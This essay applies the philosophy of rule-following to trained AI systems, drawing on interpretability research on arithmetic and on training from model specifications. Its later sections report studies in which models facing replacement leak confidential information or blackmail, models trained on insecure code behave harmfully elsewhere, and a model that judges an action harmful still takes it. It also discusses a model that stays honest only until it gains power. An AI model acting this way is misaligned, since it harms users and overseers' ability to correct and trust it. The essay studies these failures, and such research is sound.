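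Suppose a model adds column by column, with the same small, independent chance of a slip in each column. If it gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right, and 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of 50-digit sums. Qwen3-32B scored 39% and 28%. Its records show that it was not a slightly careless adder following the stated rule, though the scores alone might suggest that it was. An accuracy curve of the right shape is therefore weak evidence that a model is carrying out a particular procedure.

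Nor does a sudden collapse show that a model lacks the rule. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has acquired a rule to get worse gradually, and they treat a cliff in accuracy as a sign that it hasn't. But in Raju and Netrapalli (2026), *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, a cliff can appear even though the method stays the same. A language model has to give weight to the relevant parts of its input and ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it does this slightly wrongly, that the small errors build up over a long input, and that it writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case of their formula, the chance of a fully correct answer to a problem of length c is

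1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)),

where r is a small noise rate. If r is 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 92% at 20, 56% at 35 and 10% at 100. A model that looked perfect on short problems would then collapse on longer ones without any change of rule.

The general formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's results, which covered eight tasks and three models. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected that the model was choosing different methods for different lengths. When they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model work through the digits by one fixed procedure, the formula fitted. This supports the view that the model uses several methods when it adds in its own way, and one method with accumulating noise when the prompt imposes it.

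The exact shape of the curve is weak evidence, however. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested leading models without tools on addition and other repetitive tasks. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell too fast for the errors to be independent slips at a constant rate, but four other formulas fitted the results about equally well. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors often do look independent within problems containing the same number of close carries. Both findings can be true if the chance of a slip is fairly steady within a problem but higher in longer problems.

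Knowing where a model makes mistakes helps show which rule it is following, especially when there is a specific rival rule to test. Language models usually write a sum from left to right, so they have to write the first digit before working out the carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that they look just one column ahead. For 147 + 291, this works: the tens add up to 13, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 146 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which are too far ahead for the model to take into account. If a model follows this rule, its mistakes should mostly be in digits immediately to the left of a column that adds up to 9. A model that makes mistakes only in those places is using a specific method that agrees with addition on most sums, rather than just adding carelessly.

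The strongest evidence that a system has learned a different rule is a sharp drop in accuracy exactly where the training cases end. Barman and colleagues trained a model called Lucie-7B on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits. It got 98.6% right within that range, 13.6% with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2.3% with numbers three or four digits longer. Accumulating noise doesn't explain such a sharp drop at 31 digits. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and got nothing right beyond that length. When Barman and colleagues explicitly marked each digit's column, without adding instructions for carrying, it got 73% right at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. They admit that these tests mix two abilities, representing longer numbers and adding them.

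The basic design of some small language models allows exact addition. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition circuit directly into the parameters of two such models instead of training them on examples. While working on the models, the agent could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten sessions the finished models made no mistakes on 100 problems at each length up to 30 digits. One of the same models, when trained on the same practice problems, was less accurate on larger numbers.

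### Competence and performance

Jones gave 115 for 68 + 57 when she was tired, but nobody concluded that she couldn't add. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as the "internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". A single answer, right or wrong, isn't enough to establish or rule out competence.

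*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can lower a language model's performance, including prompt format, how text is divided into tokens, and limits on answer length. Critics sometimes hold models to standards that people wouldn't meet. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the well-known failure to count the letters in "strawberry". If a model receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", it has no direct access to the letters, so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

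Not everyone thinks the distinction between knowing a rule and being able to apply it is useful for language models. People struggle with sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually blame limited working memory, because people know the grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think extra time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, so the distinction has nothing to explain. The evidence from addition is mixed. Reasoning at length helped Llama with unfamiliar symbols. But when Barman and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to plan and calculate in steps of its own choosing, it got 14% of 35-digit sums right, fewer than when it just gave the answer.

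A tester who attributes the failures at 35 digits to performance rather than competence has to assume that the system's competence is in addition, and not in some other rule that the wrong sums would fit. The tester also has to decide which conditions only interfere with the system. Leftover digits in GPT-5's last token and limits on answer length both seem to interfere, but someone could equally say that the tokens are part of the system.

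The tester must also assume that removing an obstacle reveals an ability the system already had. This is plausible if a clearer prompt is enough, but hardly plausible if the system needs a calculator. Retraining Qwen3-0.6B with column markers falls in between, and resembles giving Jones the larger brain needed for sums too long to finish. A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by changing only the prompt, as Raju and Netrapalli did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even then, the new prompt may teach the model a procedure it would never have used without it.

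Experiments can test some of these assumptions. If splitting numbers into tokens causes mistakes, the mistakes should vary with the number of digits left over, and GPT-5's do. The developers already know that they want the model to add, so they can use the distinction to decide whether to change the prompt, provide a tool or retrain the model.

### The same training, different extensions

When a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, it is hard to know how much of a failure is due to the examples and how much to everything else. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on the same statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a code and never gave its coordinates. The models differed only in their random seed,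 which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Their final losses, the scores that training is designed to reduce, were within 5% of each other.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a new task, which was to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Accuracy on these mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although a typical model scored 0.89 on new problems of the kind it was trained on. The models that failed on mixed cases had done just as well on that familiar kind as the models that succeeded.

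Training loss would have been a poor way to choose among these models, because only two of the 27 with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalised best. In the car park example, the learner's bias towards simple rules determined how it handled cases beyond the labelled ones. Here the 278 learners had the same design and the same examples, and the differences in how they generalised came from a random number.

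The way a model represented the cities internally mattered most. Yang and Park fine-tuned two models that had done badly to match the internal representations of one that had done well, and they then scored 0.28 and 0.27 on the mixed cases. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead brought their behaviour on the original text closer to that model's, but they scored 0.07 on the mixed cases. So training one model to behave like another in familiar cases need not make it extend the rule to unfamiliar cases in the same way. These are tiny models in an artificial world, though matching internal representations also helped two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on questions that required combining facts.

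A single model can also change how it generalises during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved as training proceeds. In one test, the model is shown that 8 − 7 is 1, 1 + 1 is 2 and 192 − 189 is 3, and is asked for 68 − 60. The examples fit both "do the sum" and "give the next number", so the model may answer 8 or 4. OLMo3-32B did the sum in 81% of such tests after training on 2.17 trillion tokens. It scored 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard tests stayed steady.

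The same fine-tuning had different effects depending on the starting checkpoint. After training on computer code with security flaws, some checkpoints behaved worse in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment) and others behaved slightly better. Wen and colleagues also gave two checkpoints the same further training in mathematics. The one taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of text then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, while the one taken after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

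Generalisation is more orderly in Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. A persona here is a general pattern of behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering the user. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one area, such as medicine, with many different training settings. They then compared how often the models gave unsafe answers in that area with how often they did so in another, such as home repairs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the results lay close to a line

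z(p₂) = α + β × z(p₁),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to about 31% of repair questions, and one that does so for 84% of medical questions would reach 50% on repairs.

For medicine and home repairs, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation across models and settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and then used it to predict that model's results, the predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose unsafe answers to medical questions rose much less steeply than the other models' after training on bad advice about extreme sports. Restricting training to the last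 few layers of a model, the later stages of its calculation, let the model learn the unsafe medical advice while spreading less of it to other areas.

These results don't contradict the studies of seeds and checkpoints. Mukherjee and colleagues started from finished models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Wen and colleagues compared unfinished copies of one model. The line also predicts how often a behaviour will appear, but not which questions will trigger it. Most importantly, fitting the line requires measurements of other models in the second area. A developer can use a new model's medical answers to estimate how it will behave on home repairs only if someone has already tested other models on home repairs.

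## Whether a trained system follows a rule or only conforms to it

A trained system that has given only right answers has so far conformed to the rule. It follows the rule only if it gives those answers because the rule requires them, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to answer for that reason. It might take a mechanism that carries out the rule, a tendency to treat one's own responses as right or wrong, or membership in a community whose members correct one another. A person who can add usually has all three, so we rarely need to say which of them matters, but a trained system can have some without the others.

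### Looking for the mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network runs. They usually look for a circuit, a set of components in the network that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that describing patterns of activity one at a time isn't enough, because many behaviours come from components that interact across layers, and a circuit shows how those components affect one another.

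The best-known success involved a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 from any total above 112. So 100 + 20 is 7, much as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it got nearly all of the others right too.

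Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network had come to represent each number by angles. Given a and b, it assigns every possible answer c a total that is roughly the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

and it responds with the c that has the highest total. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, gets 1 from each of the five waves, which makes 5. The answer 15 gets 0.998 from the wave with k = 14, so that wave alone could hardly separate the two, but it gets only about 1.4 from all five. To find the cosine of a sum, the network combines the sines and cosines of the separate numbers, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Nobody had supplied it with these identities.

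The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's totals. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the calculation, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the other frequencies instead.

Similar networks can learn to multiply, but their method looked much messier until researchers stopped analysing it with waves that suit addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), such a network turns multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in this kind of clock arithmetic. If we drop multiples of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

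Large language models aren't trained only to do arithmetic, and their arithmetic looks quite different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used activation patching to locate the arithmetic circuits of four models. They ran a model on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" and saved the activity of its components. They then gave it "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activity of one component with the saved version. If this made the model less likely to respond 158 and more likely to respond 38, the component mattered to the calculation. To test the resulting circuit, they replaced the activity of each component outside it with that component's average over all the problems. In Llama3-8B, the circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance.

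Inside the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern and gave a little support to the answers that fitted it. They found no procedure for adding or subtracting. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Such patterns can together pick out a single answer. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Silencing the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually had enough relevant neurons, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

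Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that each model receives as a single token (up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B), so the column method that children learn was hardly available. Gemma4-12B writes numbers digit by digit, but Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Readout* that it forms the whole answer before writing any of it. They swapped part of the model's internal activity between pairs of two-digit answers with the same first digit. The model still wrote that first digit, but in 77.6% of cases its second digit came from the other answer. The wave-like features that explained Nanda's network explained much less in Gemma, where the directions that best matched them carried 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

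Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether Llama models use the same heuristic neurons for a bare sum, a word problem and a line of computer code. Many of the most important neurons were the same. They then took cases where a model failed at a sum in one format but solved it in another, and copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model had the right circuit but in the wrong state. But the successful run had already solved the same sum, so the copied activity may simply have contained the answer.

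The contrast between following a rule and only conforming to it fits Nanda's network and Llama better if "following" has the weaker sense that Boghossian allows for calculators, in which an internalised rule explains a device's output without being its reason for anything. Modular addition explains what Nanda's network does with every pair. In Llama, many small rules together explain each answer, and addition comes in only because training favoured rules that tended to agree with it. Llama's use of small rules doesn't by itself show that it isn't adding, since a clerk who knows by heart that 7 + 8 is 15, and who notices that two odd numbers can't make an odd total, is still adding. Nanda's network doesn't use a standard method either, because it adds with cosines, which nobody teaches.

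### What a mechanism leaves open

Kripke's sceptic can accept all these findings, since he grants every fact about Jones's brain. The mechanism explains why the network answers 100 + 20 with 7, since an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero. But we count that answer as right only because of what the designers wanted, as with the eight-digit adder that gives 44 for 200 + 100.

Another difficulty arises before the sceptic's. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and more than one consistent reading of what the parts of a circuit did. They also tested two algorithms for the task, and the network passed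 the standard causal test for both.

That causal test swaps part of a network's activity between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. It requires a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. They also achieved perfect scores on the test with language models whose parameters were still random. The sceptic did something similar when he read "count" as "quount". Researchers can block the result by allowing only linear mappings, but they need a reason to think that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that networks don't always do so.

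I would not conclude that all such readings are arbitrary.

Sutter and colleagues found that the longer a language model had trained, the simpler the mapping needed for a perfect score, which suggests that training produced some of the structure. Nanda's formula is also short, and it correctly predicted the effects of removing parts of the network.

The philosophers Friedman and Duede think that researchers rely too much on looking inside models. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), they discuss probes, small programs that learn to predict properties such as whether a sentence is true from a language model's internal activity. A successful probe could equally have found where the model represents truth or where it represents what experts widely believe, since the two nearly always go together in the examples. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers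 can rule out such alternatives only by observing the model in varied situations. They borrow an example from neuroscientists who had studied how electric fish respond to broad electrical signals. The neuroscientists tried the narrow signals that prey produce only after watching the fish hunt, and then discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

They make a good argument about underdetermination. A researcher could look for a falsehood that experts believe, which would separate the two readings of the probe. But behaviour doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic any more than circuits do, because he grants all the facts about Jones's dispositions as well as her brain.

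### Noticing a mistake

Smith habitually didn't carry, but she seemed to mean addition because she crossed out her answer of 28 when the marbles came to 38. Ginsborg's child, who counts by twos, is surprised when somebody suggests 43. Both treat some responses as mistakes, and we can check whether a trained system does too. Qwen3-32B did poorly on this when its working for 55900 + 40560 came to 100000. It wrote 96460 underneath and left both answers uncorrected.

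If a model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones, it should change the wrong ones more often when asked to check its work. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 sums right and, when asked to check them, corrects 10 of its 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of its 80 right ones. Its total rises only to 82, but it has changed half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, so its checking does distinguish between them. If it had changed a tenth of each, the changes would have been unrelated to whether the answers were right.

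A system can also compare what it does with some internal target. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small agents to coordinate when each could observe only its own state. The agents started with seven tokens and no language, and the environment echoed an agent's messages back to it. The agents developed a circuit that detected when the echo differed from the message they were going to send. Wu and Xiao supplied the echo but did not build in the comparison.

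This error detection is modest, since the agent can detect that its message came out wrong, but not that it chose the wrong message. Smith could do as much by rereading her page and confirming that she had written 28, as she meant to.

Some language models can also describe their own tendencies. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) discusses studies in which models correctly described habits they had acquired from fine-tuning, or noticed, though unreliably, a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. But a correct description of a habit covers what the model would do, not what it should do. Jones may know that she forgets to carry when she is tired, but she regards this as a fault because she also thinks she should carry.

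A model's judgement about what it should do may have little influence on what it does. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often judged an action harmful when asked separately, but took it in the test.

People also act against their own standards. A driver who thinks speeding is wrong may speed when she is late, but we still believe she accepts the rule if she slows down when a passenger reminds her and doesn't dispute the fine. Her judgement affects how she drives, though not always enough to stop her speeding. A language model could instead have learned from text what people call harmful, and from other training how to finish a task, without what it learned about harm affecting how it does the task. Its verdicts would then show that it can classify actions, but would be poor evidence of how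 it will act. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to find out whether changing the model's verdict changes what it does.

### Taking part in a practice

Fenoglio denies that any of this could make a language model a rule-follower. He draws on Brandom's idea that speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, and argues that only the person does this in a conversation with a language model. People decide whether the output is correct, they answer for what happens if someone acts on it, and it counts for nothing until one of them takes it up. To make a commitment, he says, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge them, impose sanctions, and withdraw their entitlement to be believed. This test is "not behavioral but positional", so no benchmark could show that a model had passed it.

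Fenoglio takes part of his support for this from Kripke. He accepts that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to go on, and infers that correctness must come from a shared practice. But Kripke's argument applies to isolated people as much as to isolated machines, and a good calculator would agree with us often enough to meet the conditions of Kripke's sceptical solution. Fenoglio needs Brandom's stricter account of what participants in a practice do to exclude machines.

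One reply is that training is itself a practice of correction. Wittgenstein stressed that people go on in the same way largely because others have trained them to, and that without a shared upbringing they might understand the same order differently. Developers similarly train a model on examples of how people go on, grade its responses and adjust it when it departs from what they want. Users then correct it in conversation, and developers may use their complaints in the next round of training. On this view, a model and a pupil learn differently, but both can continue a series because people have corrected them.

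Fenoglio thinks training on human feedback only makes a model produce what its graders preferred. He writes that the model can't take in their reasons "because there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". He concludes this too quickly, since researchers have found internal states in these systems that stand for numbers and help determine the answers. The two sides disagree about whether any such state could count as a reason.

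His argument about who corrects whom is stronger. Sellars expected trainees to become trainers eventually. A pupil can ask why 1004 is wrong, and sometimes the teacher turns out to have misread the exercise. During ordinary training, a model can't contest a score. If the label is wrong, the adjustment still moves the model towards the wrong answer. In conversation, though, a model can object to a correction and persuade the user to withdraw it. Models also grade the responses of other models. But when a model gives bad advice, the people who deployed it have to apologise, pay or explain themselves.

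Friedman and Duede discuss a view of the mind on which describing what people believe or want also helps to shape those beliefs and desires. A child whose parents call her honest learns what they expect of an honest person. If people acquire such attitudes this way, developers might do something similar with language models. But Friedman and Duede point out that we would have to study whether a model had taken on the norms, which conflicts with Fenoglio's claim that no behaviour could bear on the matter. Fenoglio says that greater ability alone can't make models participants, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give them that standing. If they could, people would presumably want to know how a model behaves before giving it that standing.

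### When conforming is enough

Because harm depends on what a system does, a system that conformed to the intended rule in every case it met would do no more damage than one that followed it. People can check conformity directly if the system is small enough. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 pairs, so they didn't need to know about the cosines to find out how often it was right. Nobody can try every input to a language model, so it helps to know why the model conforms.

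A mechanism that treats all numbers alike gives some reason to trust it with new ones. If the system relies on a bag of heuristics instead, testers can look for sums where the heuristics give the right answer little support. A system that detects its mistakes can limit the damage from a wrong response if the damage is reversible. Standing in a practice matters mostly for deciding who is responsible. Fenoglio concludes that alignment is a matter of engineering constraints, and compares a model that exploits its scoring to an aircraft with metal fatigue, which is dangerous even though it has no desires. The comparison is fair as far as safety goes, because engineers have to prevent the failure whatever they call it.

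Following a rule seems to offer more protection than conforming to it against the kind of model Arvan fears, which tells the truth only until it gains power. A model that told the truth because honesty required it would have the same reason to do so afterwards. But developers can't use this to answer his argument, because all their evidence that the model was following the rule would come from before it had power.

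Following the wrong rule is also no safer than only conforming to it. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin towards the right-hand wall. If it had also detected and corrected any departure from that course, it would have missed the coin more reliably.

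## Stating the rule as well as giving examples

The company with the car park barrier labelled ten of the 16 possible inputs, and 64 rules still fitted those labels. One sentence would have excluded 63 of them: "Open for cars with a permit, but at weekends only if the driver has also booked, and otherwise stay shut." A written rule covers cases that nobody has labelled, including the Sunday cars the company forgot. A written reason can also help with such cases. A learner that knows why the company wants bookings at weekends could work out what to do on a public holiday. But written rules and reasons help only a reader who interprets them as the writer meant, and Kripke's regress of interpretations starts there. Language models can take in written rules and reasons, so researchers can test how much these add to the examples.

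### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

One possible source of the standard for the X-ray classifier was a specification in the form of a line in a contract. For language models, the specification is often a long public document. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published one.

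The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style and updated the "chain of command", which determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

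In the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, the chain had five levels. Root rules were at the top, and nobody could override them. They were followed by OpenAI's rules for particular products, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which a user could override without saying so. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing. The model also had to respect the "letter and spirit" of instructions. If a developer has set it up to give recipes and cooking advice and a user asks for the sports news, the model should offer to help with cooking instead. The developer never prohibited sports, but the Spec treats the request as contrary to the spirit of the developer's instructions.

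*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the document gives the reasons behind its guidance. People often contrast OpenAI and Anthropic by saying that OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and Anthropic more on judgement. The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec may have narrowed the difference, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds them philosophically and practically similar.

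Both companies distinguish what they intend from what their models do. Anthropic admits that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has said the same of the current Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a revision of the Spec, may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, as the CoinRun agent did.

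OpenAI treats the Model Spec partly as a standard for its models' behaviour and partly as a description of it. The text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and when a model has learned something in training that conflicts with it, OpenAI may change either the model or the text. Changing the text can be reasonable, because the writers sometimes learn from a surprising response that they asked for the wrong thing. But they need some standard other than the text to decide that. In that case the text is a record of what OpenAI wants, and it can be wrong, as the doctors' labels on the X-rays can.

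It also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, before the one in October. Under the 2025 text, a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. The same response to the same question on the same day could therefore be right for one model and wrong for its successor.

### The same responses with different explanations

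Publishing a document doesn't change what a model would do unless developers use the text, for example by including it in the model's input, grading responses against it, or training the model on it. To find out what an explanation adds to examples, researchers keep the examples fixed and vary the explanation.

Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which gave the phenomenon its name. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asked for help with code and the response contained security flaws without mentioning them. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving harmful advice. In a second set of examples, the responses contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this set hardly misbehaved.

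The insecure code fits the rule "harm the user without telling them" in the first set and "give the user what they asked for" in the second. Betley and colleagues didn't hold the examples entirely fixed, since each one includes the request as well as the response. But a trainer who looked only at the code would have seen no difference between the two sets and had no reason to expect one model to be worse than the other.

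Inoculation prompting, which researchers introduced later in 2025, uses this effect. Suppose that all the responses in a training set are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developers want the model to learn only the capitals. They add an instruction to the training inputs telling the model to speak Spanish, and leave it out when people use the finished model. In an experiment of this kind by Tan and colleagues, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already makes Spanish responses likely, so training does little to increase the model's tendency to use Spanish. The inputs contain no instruction to use capitals, so the model has to learn them as a habit.

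In both experiments, the explanation accompanied each example. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a separate training stage instead. A language model is usually pretrained on an enormous amount of text and fine-tuned later. The paper adds a stage between the two, where the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons for it. The fine-tuning examples stay the same.

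In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples showed a model expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

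The documents and the examples worked together. Li and colleagues tested models that had trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, and these generalised less well than models that had trained on both. In the car park, a preference for short rules, which the company had not chosen, determined what the learner did with unlabelled cars. The cheese documents likewise guided how the models extended their examples to new cases, but here the trainers had written the preference themselves.

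### Reasons and misconduct

Li and colleagues also ran a test with higher stakes than a preference for cheap cheese. In it, a language model manages a company's email, reads in the messages that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. They wrote a specification that discusses why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short, ordinary conversations, without an email account or tools, in which the model behaved as the specification recommends.

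After both stages, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents may become unnecessary with enough fine-tuning. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, provided the conversations included reasoning. Both versions' rates were then close to zero, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them.

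Anthropic researchers also found that showing a model why to behave well reduced misconduct more than showing it only what to do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant has a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal and never takes it. Although the scenarios closely resembled those in the test, the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethical obligations, and the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3%.

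Both sets contained the right action, so it can't account for the difference. But the discussion of ethics may not be the model's reason for acting well. Qwen3-32B wrote out columns of addition that played no part in reaching its answers, and a model could likewise learn to write admirable paragraphs that play no part in what it does. The drop in misconduct is the evidence that training did more than this, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses because of the considerations it cites or because training on those paragraphs made it resemble a kind of character who refuses.

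Results from a different set of examples are harder to explain as practice for the test, because in these examples a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 28 times as much text made from the test-like scenarios. As the final step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each response while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. The rate of misconduct was about 1% with this step and 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped it. Here the constitution affected behaviour through the quality of the examples, and the model being trained did not need to see its text.

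They also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in one scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted after later training that rewarded harmless responses. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and so did the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what a standard requires of Claude without fully responding as if the standard were its own.

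One small result supports the idea behind inoculation prompting. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing, then removed the instruction after training. This reduced misconduct more than training on the same responses without the instruction. The instruction made bad behaviour more likely, so training had to change the model more to produce the good responses. In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, the instruction encouraged the behaviour being trained.

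### When the documents make no difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports much less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents in which a fictional AI faces a choice and does the right thing, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. A second copy trained on documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

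On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversation tests, the copy trained on stories of good AIs and the copy trained on stories of bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark of concern for human welfare, the copy trained on stories of bad AIs did better than the one trained on stories of good AIs. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

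OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios, and it lists discussions of the model's own specification among the things still to try. The use of fiction can't be the whole explanation, because fictional stories helped in Anthropic's experiments. The training that followed the documents seems more important. Li and colleagues followed theirs with examples of the intended behaviour, and the combination had a much larger effect than either alone. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasted through training that rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's models went through long training that rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which did little to reinforce anything they had learned from the stories.

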